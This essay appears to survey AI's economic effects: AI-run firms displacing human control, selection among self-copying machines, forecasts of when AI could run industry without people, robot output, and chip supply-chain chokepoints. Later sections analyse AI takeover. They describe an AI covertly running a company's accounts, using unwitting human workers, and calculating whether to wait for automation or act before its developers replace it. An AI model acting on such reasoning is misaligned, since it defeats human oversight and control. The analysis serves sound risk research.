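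These differences can be modest and still shift most production to AI-run firms. If fifty of a hundred equal-sized firms keep people in charge and grow by 6 percent a year, while the other fifty hand control to AI and grow by 10 percent, the AI-run firms will account for three quarters of total output after 30 years and nine tenths after 60. This can happen without any firm going bankrupt or the number of owners falling.

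As wages shrink as a share of the economy, so does workers' spending, and firms pay more attention to other customers. More of the economy's output might be power stations and computers for AI-run firms, which sell mostly to each other. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between people who are richer than before but no longer decide what the economy makes, and people who can't afford food or housing because AI-run firms have bid up the price of land and energy. People might get little warning from wages. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' illustrations, based on work by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

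Governments could use taxes to correct this, but they too need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue often pay less attention to their citizens because they need them less. A government that got its money from AI companies and used AI for policing might do the same. Rivalry between countries would make it risky for a government to hold back on AI, just as rivalry between firms would make it risky for a company.

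Culture could change in the same direction. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI may find it harder to organise against its spread, and companies that profit from AI can pay for advertising and lobbying. Even a good remedy, such as using taxes on AI to support everyone, could have a drawback. People would no longer starve, but they would depend on a government that doesn't need them.

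Each step is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. The steady share of wages in US income shows that a century of automation did not push people out of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks, so people could move into others, whereas AI might do the new tasks as well. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on AI that can replace people almost completely, and today's AI does very little physical work.

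Human oversight may also not always be a handicap. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI without good controls will often make too many mistakes to be worth using. This is probably true as long as people can still spot the mistakes. The oil comparison also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one.

### Machines that choose what the next machines run

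*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a market in which firms stop making things for people, even though people own everything and no firm has any power over prices. It is not obvious why this would happen, because even if every worker lost their job, the owners of the AI-run firms would usually still want cars, houses and holidays.

Each firm in their model has one machine. The machine's software first makes a set number of new machines, each with a copy of the same software, and then uses any remaining capacity to make goods for people. People can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

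Suppose each machine can make three units of output, and an ordinary machine makes one replacement for itself and two units of goods. A copying error causes a few machines to make 1.1 replacements and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell them apart, both kinds get the same electricity, and the faulty kind grows by 10 percent a generation. If nothing else changes and the faulty kind begins as one machine in a thousand, it will be as common as the ordinary kind after about 73 generations. A machine that makes even more copies can then displace it, and the process ends only when machines make nothing but more machines.

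Buyers could prevent this if they understood the software perfectly, but Ely and Szentes show that an almost perfect understanding is not enough. With perfect understanding, buyers would pay nothing for a machine that made too many copies, so its owner would lose money by running it and that kind of machine would die out.

Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made to within plus or minus 0.1, and larger errors are steadily rarer than smaller ones. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading is never above 1.1, and a higher reading means the machine is faulty. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives such a reading one time in eight. If people destroy its copies whenever that happens, machines of this kind will die out. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies gives such a reading only one time in 200, so its kind will grow by about 0.5 percent a generation. More accurate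 measurements would make the successful faults smaller but wouldn't eliminate them.

This result depends partly on the pattern of errors. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would be detectable one time in 20, and destroying its copies each time would be enough to eliminate its kind. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the largest errors are vanishingly rare. Their result also doesn't establish how long the process takes. At 0.5 percent a generation, faulty machines that began as one in a million would need about 2,800 generations to become as common as ordinary ones. That would take nearly eight years if machines copied themselves daily, but 2,800 years if they did so yearly.

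The model's most questionable assumption is that software copies itself onto new machines without anyone choosing it. Today, people decide which AI to run on a new data centre's chips, and they can replace it. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans, points out that people can select AIs for obedience and docility, much as they have bred tame animals. If they do, even a ruthless market might not favour selfish AIs. But the paper accepts that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. AI does a growing share of AI development, so the model may become more relevant if people stop checking that work closely.

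### Whether law could protect a weaker group

In Ely and Szentes's final state, people still own all the firms and all the electricity, but both are worth nothing, because the machines make nothing that people could buy with the income from them. If all the owners cut off the power together, the machines would stop, but no single owner supplies enough electricity to make a difference.

This is awkward for Barnett, who thinks that property and law could protect people even if AIs did nearly all the work. He points out that any one person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined. Everyone else could easily kill her and take what she has, but she doesn't live in fear because the law protects her. He thinks the law could protect people's property in the same way if AIs became collectively much stronger than humans.

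One objection is that AIs might be better investors. Suppose people start with 99 percent of all capital, and their capital grows by 2 percent a year after they pay for what they consume. AIs, or AI-run firms that pay no dividends, start with the other 1 percent and reinvest everything they earn, so their capital grows by 10 percent a year. The two sides have equal amounts after about 61 years. After 100 years, people have only 5 percent of the total, although they are seven times as rich as at the start.

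Barnett could accept all of this and say that people who are seven times richer have little to complain about. That would be a good point if the things they wanted to buy had not become much more expensive. But they would no longer decide what most of the economy was for, and they would depend on laws that whoever controlled the other 95 percent might find inconvenient. The law protects weak individuals today partly because the police, judges and voters are people like them, who might need the same protection. If AIs took over those roles, the protection would depend on the AIs' goals or on whoever gave them orders.

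### What competition can and can't prevent

Competition protects people from a firm that charges too much or makes things they don't want, because they can buy from someone else. It also constrains UberTool as long as other firms can get similar tools. But it can't protect people from a change that is profitable for every firm, such as replacing human managers, because the firms that refuse will shrink.

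Some measures against one danger would therefore make the other worse. If a government broke up a dominant AI company, no single owner could dictate what the economy made. But the smaller companies might be quicker to replace people because, unlike a monopoly, a firm with thin profits can't afford to employ people it doesn't need. An agreement among companies to keep people in charge of important decisions would ease that pressure, but the companies could also agree to fix prices. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem, but only in the countries that passed it.

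## Whether AI could run industry without people

How long people keep a say over production depends largely on how long AI needs their labour. An AI that could earn more by running mines with its own machines than by trading with people would have less reason to trade. Competition can push people out of an industry only if AI can do their work. At present it can't, and if people stopped digging ore, repairing power lines and building data centres, AI systems would soon stop running.

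### What self-sufficiency would take

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposed a test for when this dependence ends. Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them.

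Without people, AIs would find it hard just to stay switched on, because robots would have to run and repair the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips. It would be harder still for the AIs to grow. At first they might fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, refine it into silicon, slice the silicon into wafers and etch the wafers into chips. They would also have to build new data centres and power stations, and make and repair the robots that did all this. If a mine ran out or their pollution damaged something they relied on, they would have to find a way around it.

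An AI might know how to do all of these jobs and still fail the test because it had too few robots. If people were still running the power stations by hand when they died, the grid might collapse before the AI could replace them. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI can do and what it is used to do would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because chipmakers and AI developers would race to automate their own work.

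In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she breaks the process into stages by asking what would happen to an industry if all the people left. Farmers without machines would probably lose well over 90 percent of their yields, but if the people left, farm output today would fall to zero because no tractor can run a farm. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could produce something by themselves, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner only makes the computer play worse.

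A barely self-sufficient AI would only need to be adequate at running the industries that produce it. It could therefore exist while people still did much of the work and did it better. Nobody would have a reason to stop all human work to test whether AI could run these industries alone, so people might not know when it had become self-sufficient.

### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate for the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and that it is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

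Lee's scepticism comes mostly from writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots that drove at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is far bigger now, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects they needed too much repair and earned too little. Waymo's driverless taxis work too, but he expects the company to need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

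Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is probably the AI that controls them, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful almost at once, and factories would already be producing more of them every year. Lee thinks nobody has yet built the robot that the world would need to mass-produce. Once someone has a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to make a hundred million or a billion cheap and reliable ones.

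### Hands and repairs

The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, which people find hard, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so developers have no such data to train an AI on. Others reply that engineers can work around this. Self-driving cars, for example, have cameras that are worse than eyes, but many also have radar and lasers.

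Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware does not hold robots back. He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons have operated with them. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, a pair of rigid, cable-operated fingers with no sense of touch. In these cases a good brain made up for a crude hand, and Binder expects a capable AI to do the same. AIs could also change the work to suit the machine, for example by fixing a tool directly to a robot's arm. Lee accepts part of this, and says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

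Cleverness helps less with breakdowns. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas Lee describes a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But if a motor in its elbow wore out every week, the robot would do only about $5,000 worth of work between repairs. If each repair cost $4,000, the robot would take about 29 weeks to pay for itself. If each repair cost $5,100, it would never pay for itself.

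Without people, robots would also have to do the repairs. If a robot broke down after every 100 hours of work and another robot took 10 hours to fix it, a tenth of all robot work would go to repairs. If each repair took 100 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else.

Firms may also have little reason to automate every task. Lee notes that a simple machine bolted to the floor can often do 90 percent of a job more cheaply than a humanoid could, as long as a person brings it the parts. A factory owner who wants to save money can keep that person, but an AI that wanted to survive without people would have to automate the rest of the job too.

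### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this tacit knowledge exists only in their heads. AI Impacts likewise notes that chip engineers learn a lot through apprenticeship and that other organisations have struggled to copy them. The outsiders in Lee's example would have capable hands and brains but would lack this knowledge, and an AI with excellent robots might have the same problem.

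Nobody has tried this, and "decades" is a guess. Cotra replies that developers will train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating a skilled chip worker's job would be profitable. She also expects AIs to get much better at learning from textbooks and from their own mistakes, so they would do an unfamiliar task badly at first but would eventually manage it.

Lee wondered how much profit there would be in automating the rest of a chip factory, since the routine jobs are probably automated already and replacing the remaining people might not make it run much faster. Collier answered that the shortage of trained staff is one reason it is hard to open new factories outside Taiwan, and that demand for AI chips is already straining the existing ones. This is a good reason to expect heavy investment in automating chipmaking, but it applies less well to the thousands of suppliers further up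 the chain, some of which make a single obscure part. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will learn such jobs together, much as language models learned essays, code and conversation from one broad training process.

In the thought experiment, the hardest case for an AI is losing everyone at once. If AI took over the work gradually, it could watch the engineers, ask them questions and make mistakes while they were there to correct them. Other robots could then copy what one had learned. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot that sort good products from faulty ones in a working factory. By the company's account, the first workstation took about four months to set up and later ones took a week or two. Sorting products is much easier than running a chip factory, but the example shows how much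 less time it can take to set up a skill after a machine has learned it once.

### How many people AI would still need

AI might be able to run industry without most people long before it could run it without anyone. Cotra asked Lee about a society of AIs kept going by about a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces so the AIs could direct them. Lee thought something like this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine jams, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable. These jobs are all over the world, so one small group in one place could not do them.

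Cotra and Lee disagree less than their figures of thousands and tens of millions of people suggest. Cotra's figure was for a future with millions of capable robots, in which people did only the leftover tasks. She also guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. Lee still thought thousands would be too few in the future she described, though he wasn't sure of his own figure.

A small difference in the share of work machines can do makes a large difference in how many people are still needed. Suppose supporting the world's AI took 50 million people. If machines did 99 percent of the work, the rest would still take 500,000 people, and if they did 99.99 percent, it would take 5,000. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long it would take to handle the remaining ones.

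Binder is less worried about the tasks left to people. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects AIs to have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. His argument shows that an AI-run economy could grow large while still depending on people. But as long as it depended on them for that one task, they could halt the whole economy by refusing to do it.

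### The robots that exist

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, and 59 percent of the new ones went to China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Even so, the world average is only 152 robots for every 10,000 employees (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

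Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. The Taiwanese news site DIGITIMES (2026) reported that the firm's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September. These totals are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone.

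It is also unclear how many of these robots do useful work. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that more than 85 percent of those deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 and warehousing at 5 percent. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* quotes a rival firm as saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent. Counterpoint and the rival firm may be counting different things, since "commercial" might include a robot that greets visitors at a theme park, and Counterpoint found that shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the recent growth. Either way, there is little sign yet that factories depend on humanoids to stay open.

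### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Suppose manufacturers start by making 10,000 humanoid robots a year and want to make 100 million, a 10,000-fold increase. This would take about 13 years if output doubled every year (2^13 = 8,192) and a little over eight years if it tripled (3^8 = 6,561).

Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026, so the industry has already passed the starting point, though this matters less than it might seem.

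| Robots made in the first year | Years to 100 million a year if output doubles yearly | Years if output triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| 50,000 | 11.0 | 6.9 |

Robot output of 50,000 in 2026 would reach 100 million a year in 2037 if it doubled each year, or in 2033 if it tripled. Cotra's ten years end in early 2036, between those dates. She also thinks AIs might need only millions of robots to sustain themselves. Even if output only doubled each year, it would reach 5 million a year by 2033.

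The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which is the main uncertainty. Denain and Rivière warn that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base and that most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing. Humanoid makers will run out of these buyers long before they have sold 100 million robots. The annual volume of industrial robots, which have an established market, grew by 11 percent in 2025. At that rate, it would take about 49 years to rise from 600,000 to 100 million.

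A shortage of parts could also slow robot production. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, which are precise gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the strength to move a limb. The world's entire current supply of certain types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Very dexterous hands would make the shortage worse because they need many actuators. Tesla's current design has around 50 in each hand. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

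These limits are not very tight, however. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand was almost unlimited. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If annual production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, it would reach only 800,000 in 2030, and if it tripled, about 4 million.

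They assume that people run the factories. If robots could build robots, growth might continue for much longer. Binder estimated how fast such an economy could grow, using official American tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that with 2017 production methods and no human labour, an economy that reinvested everything it could would double its physical output roughly once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. An economy that kept half its output for people would double every 20 months. But the first doubling of total output would take several years, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder also assumes that AI can do all the physical work, a point that Cotra and Lee dispute.

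The number of robots in use also depends on how long they last, not just on how many are made each year. To keep 100 million in use, manufacturers would have to replace 10 million a year if each lasted ten years, but 1.2 billion a year if each lasted a month. And if those 100 million robots could walk and dance but not repair a pump, AI would still depend on people as much as it does now.

### Routes that bypass robots

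Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and simple machines in biology laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These might resemble bacteria, which build themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AIs might eventually run inside these tiny machines.

This would avoid the slow work of building factories. A machine that copied itself every six hours would have about 270 million descendants after a week. If each weighed as much as a typical bacterium, together they would weigh less than a thousandth of a gram. After a second week at the same rate, they would weigh about 70 kilograms, and their growth would soon be limited by how fast they could find food and energy.

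Bacteria show that self-copying machines of this size are possible, but they can't make chips or run an AI. Lee thinks a clever enough AI would probably find a solution eventually, though it might need an entirely different kind of technology that took decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch and runs on what a bird eats. Cotra finds it hard to consider this route very unlikely, because she expects AIs far more intelligent than the best human scientists to discover new technology much faster than Lee thinks they will. There is no production trend to extrapolate, so the disagreement is about how far intelligence can replace years of experiments.

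### Whether needing people makes AI safe

Some writers think AI's dependence on people keeps people safe. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that even a superintelligent AI would be constrained by its need for the chip industry, which relies on rare machines, expensive factories and tacit knowledge. If the economy collapsed, the AI would lose its supply of chips.

AI Impacts uses this dependence to answer Yudkowsky's image of everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. An AI that did this today would also destroy itself, because its power stations would fail without their operators and its chips, which AI Impacts expects to last five to seven years, would wear out with nobody to make new ones. An AI with long-term goals would be foolish to take that risk before it had shown that it could replace the whole supply chain. It might test its skills first, but an AI practising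 chipmaking would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals.

Some people in online discussions have replied that an AI could survive on what was left. It could run a few copies on off-grid solar panels, then use remote-controlled robots to collect chips from empty houses and data centres and slowly rebuild. The AI might survive killing everyone this way, but it would give up nearly all its computing power for a long and uncertain recovery. Unless it was in a great hurry, it would do better to keep people alive.

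AI's dependence on human workers is therefore a fairly good argument against early human extinction, but a much weaker one against humans losing control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. Germany, for example, kept control of occupied France while relying on French workers.

An AI might not even have to threaten anyone. The tens of millions of people who sustain today's AI work for wages, and most of them don't know what their work is for. A miner in Chile digs copper no matter who buys it. If an AI took control of a company's accounts, it could keep paying the same suppliers, and the miner would notice nothing. Lee hopes that people would refuse to take orders from an AI through an earpiece, but they might not know the orders came from an AI.

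The number of people an AI needs affects how it could control them. To keep tens of millions at work, it would have to leave shops, hospitals, banks and police more or less as they are, and a large strike or a hostile government could still cut off its power. If it needed only a few thousand, Cotra points out, coerced or willing collaborators might be enough. She therefore wants someone to map every step in producing AI, count the people at each one and see how fast the total falls.

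A misaligned AI could also wait until the total had fallen. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 90 percent chance in ten years, after people had automated most of industry. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that its developers will replace it, it has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years, and so about a 31 percent chance of succeeding by waiting, which is better than acting now. If the yearly chance of replacement is 20 percent, waiting gives it only about a 10 percent chance of success, and it does better to act at once, while it still needs people. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have more reason to wait, since replacement would do little to hinder those goals.

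An AI that waited would need to do little to end its dependence on people, because companies would be doing that work for it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI gaining control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could make a takeover possible sooner. Companies would build this infrastructure to make chips and electricity more cheaply, and most of their work would look like ordinary progress.

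## Whether supply-chain dependence weakens or strengthens a leader

Until machines can run all of industry, whoever leads in AI will depend on suppliers it doesn't control. Any of them might refuse to sell, which would hold the leader back. But a leader might also control a step in production that everyone else needs, and could then threaten to cut them off. Which matters more depends on who controls such steps and how long others would take to replace or work around them.

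### From quartz to a data centre

An AI chip begins as quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared how concentrated each step of the supply chain was in July 2026. Smelters turn quartz into silicon metal, 87 percent of which comes from China. Five firms then make 90 percent of the wafers that chipmakers work on. Some chips also need gallium, a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and China produces about 99 percent of all gallium.

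Nvidia and a few other firms design the chips, using software that comes mostly from three companies. To print the finest patterns on a wafer, a factory needs an extreme ultraviolet light machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chipmaking. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including simpler chips, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

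The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data very quickly. Only three companies make this memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the market in the same quarter at 50 percent, Samsung's at 33 percent and Micron's at 18 percent. TSMC then joins most of the world's AI processors to their memory, a step called advanced packaging.

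Economists often summarise shares like these in an index by squaring each firm's or country's percentage and adding up the results. The index is 10,000 for a single supplier and 2,500 for four equal ones. American regulators call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. In the table, the index for memory is calculated from Counterpoint Research's shares, and the other figures are Akimitsu's.

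| Step | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon metal | China, 87% | 7,590 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 50% | 3,900 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models | Top developer, 19% | 1,150 |

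Most public argument about monopoly in AI concerns the last row, which is the least concentrated. The figure for models is rough because it comes from a single website that passes users' requests to many developers. But the gap in concentration between models and machines is so large that better data would probably not close it.

The finished chips need electricity, and access to it is limited more by delays than by monopoly. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes how data centres helped use up the grid's capacity in west London, where some housing developers heard in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. No single company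 controls this step, but a regulator or a local government can delay it.

The main bottleneck in AI chip production can change within a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and memory by the second half of 2025, when four American chip designers were buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the packaging shortage had spread to the equipment and materials that packaging needs. Suppliers recognize that these shortages give them bargaining power, and Chen (2026) writes in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that TSMC has become increasingly open about its own.

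### A map of who depends on whom

Market shares describe one step of the supply chain at a time. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) shows how the organisations are linked. Cen and colleagues searched the web for deals and partnerships involving 36 developers of AI models, one month at a time from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded, owned or regulated whom from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs. The map, from November 2026, contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that rarely appear. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the relationships by hand. They found 45 correct on every point and one with the wrong status, and couldn't check the other four.

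The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 percent of the links between companies. Computing hardware is the most concentrated part of the map. It includes 740 companies, but its links are as concentrated as if they were split equally among 18. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and two of their measures support this. But the third, the number of equal companies that would give the same concentration, has also risen, which would normally mean that concentration is falling.

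To look for chokepoints, they grouped the organisations into clusters whose members share many links, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. Google had the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. In hardware alone, Nvidia had 165, more than three times as many as AMD in second place. TSMC came eighth with 27, and ASML wasn't in the top ten.

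This result is strange because Nvidia would have no advanced chips to sell without TSMC, and TSMC couldn't make them without ASML. A company with five customers who have no other supplier has more power over them than a company has over five hundred customers who could switch. Another of the map's measures, which ranks organisations by how far up the supply chain they are, does put TSMC first.

The map's coverage is also uneven. The searches were in English and started from model developers, so coverage gets thinner towards the mines and refineries, where Akimitsu found some of the greatest concentration. Secret contracts don't appear. A press release about a small trial can count for as much as an order for a million chips. The United States ended up in the same cluster as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, presumably because so many articles are about American attempts to restrict Chinese companies.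 The map is a good guide to who deals with whom, but it doesn't show what would happen if one of them stopped.

### Why a large share may give little leverage

A supplier's power over its customers depends on how long they would take to replace it, how much they have in stock and how well they can manage with less. A supplier with 90 percent of a market has little leverage if its customers can switch next week. If switching takes two years, customers with two years of supplies may still be safe. Those with six months of supplies face an 18-month gap, though they can shorten it by using less.

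An input's cost is also a poor guide to how much production depends on it. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, and the processors themselves only 13 or 14 percent. Losing either would stop production. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so Akimitsu argues that a higher price would hardly matter, but that losing it altogether could halt a factory.

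Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If an input's price rises by 1 percent relative to other inputs and firms cut their relative use of it by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, firms can't substitute at all, like a car maker that needs four wheels for every car. A standard formula for output is

Y = [0.99 × X^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.01 × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

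where σ is the elasticity, E is an input that accounts for 1 percent of costs, and X is everything else. Both inputs and output start at 1. Suppose half the supply of E disappears and X stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents all become −1, so output is 1 / (0.99 + 0.01/0.5) = 1/1.01, a fall of about 1 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output if half the input is lost | Fall if 90% of it is lost |
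|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |

The same shortage could therefore cause severe or minor damage, depending on the elasticity of substitution. Output falls by 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 but only 1 percent at 0.5, so most of the difference comes from very low elasticities. Damage also grows faster than the size of the shortage. At any elasticity below 1, losing the input completely would reduce output to zero.

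Elasticity rises with time because people find more ways to adapt. On the first day, a factory can only use its stocks or stop. Within weeks it can waste less and reserve its stocks for its most profitable products. Within months it can find another seller, and within years engineers can redesign the product or build a new supply. A VoxEU analysis of Germany's dependence on Russian energy argued that the losses would depend crucially on how long people had to adjust, but that some substitution would be possible even in the short run.

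A whole economy can also adapt in ways that a single firm can't. If a fertiliser plant runs out of gas, it has to close, but farmers can buy fertiliser from abroad. The plant's elasticity may be close to zero while the country's is much higher.

### Germany without Russian gas

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested Germany's dependence on Russian energy. Russia had supplied 55 percent of Germany's gas and 30 percent of its primary energy the year before, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). German industry leaders warned that losing the gas would cause an economic collapse. *What if?*, first published that March by nine economists including Moll and Schularick, forecast that a halt to Russian energy imports would cost between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP in the short run. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such use of mathematical models irresponsible.

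In their main scenario, gas supplies fell by 30 percent, as the historian Adam Tooze explained in a review of the debate. With an elasticity of only 0.1, the formula above gives a 2.3 percent drop in output for this cut, which is within their range.

Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline in June and stopped them at the end of August. Germany bought more gas from Norway and elsewhere, and opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December, less than ten months after the invasion. Households and firms used roughly a fifth less gas that winter. The economy had a mild recession but did not collapse. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) credits both high prices, which gave everyone a reason to save gas, and the government's success in finding new supplies.

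Some people suffered much more than the GDP figures indicate. German real wages fell by more in 2022 than in any year since 1950. The chemical company BASF closed an ammonia plant. *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023) suggests that the shock may have been major for BASF but not for the economy as a whole. Germany also outbid poorer countries for liquefied gas, and Pakistan had power cuts as a result.

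Germany faced easier conditions than the economists had modelled. Russia kept some gas flowing until the end of August, which gave Germany six months to fill its storage tanks, and the winter was mild. If the gas had stopped in March, the losses would probably have been larger, though perhaps still within the forecast.

Russia had leverage for about a year, while Germany feared a gas cut-off and hurried to prepare for one. After the cut-off, Russia had nothing left to threaten Germany with and had lost its best customer. Gazprom, the state gas company, reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years for 2023. Norway became Germany's largest supplier and gained some of the leverage Russia had given up.

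Moll and colleagues think Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 has lessons for a break with China or a conflict over Taiwan, because market economies have a "tremendous ability to adapt". This may be too optimistic for chips. Norwegian gas heats a house as well as Russian gas, and ships were available to bring in more, but only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

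### China's rare earths, twice

Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, catalysts and glass polish. In 2010 China mined about 97 percent of them and cut its export quotas by about 40 percent. That September, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and traders reported that shipments to Japan then stopped for about two months. Japan released the captain within three weeks, although it may have done so for other reasons.

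Prices of several rare earths rose more than tenfold within a year, which hurt Japanese manufacturers most. But the high prices encouraged people to adapt. Glassmakers recycled their polish, oil refiners used less rare earth in their catalysts, and smugglers carried supplies out of China. Japan helped pay for an Australian mine, and an American mine reopened. Most of the price increase had reversed by 2013, and China abolished its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

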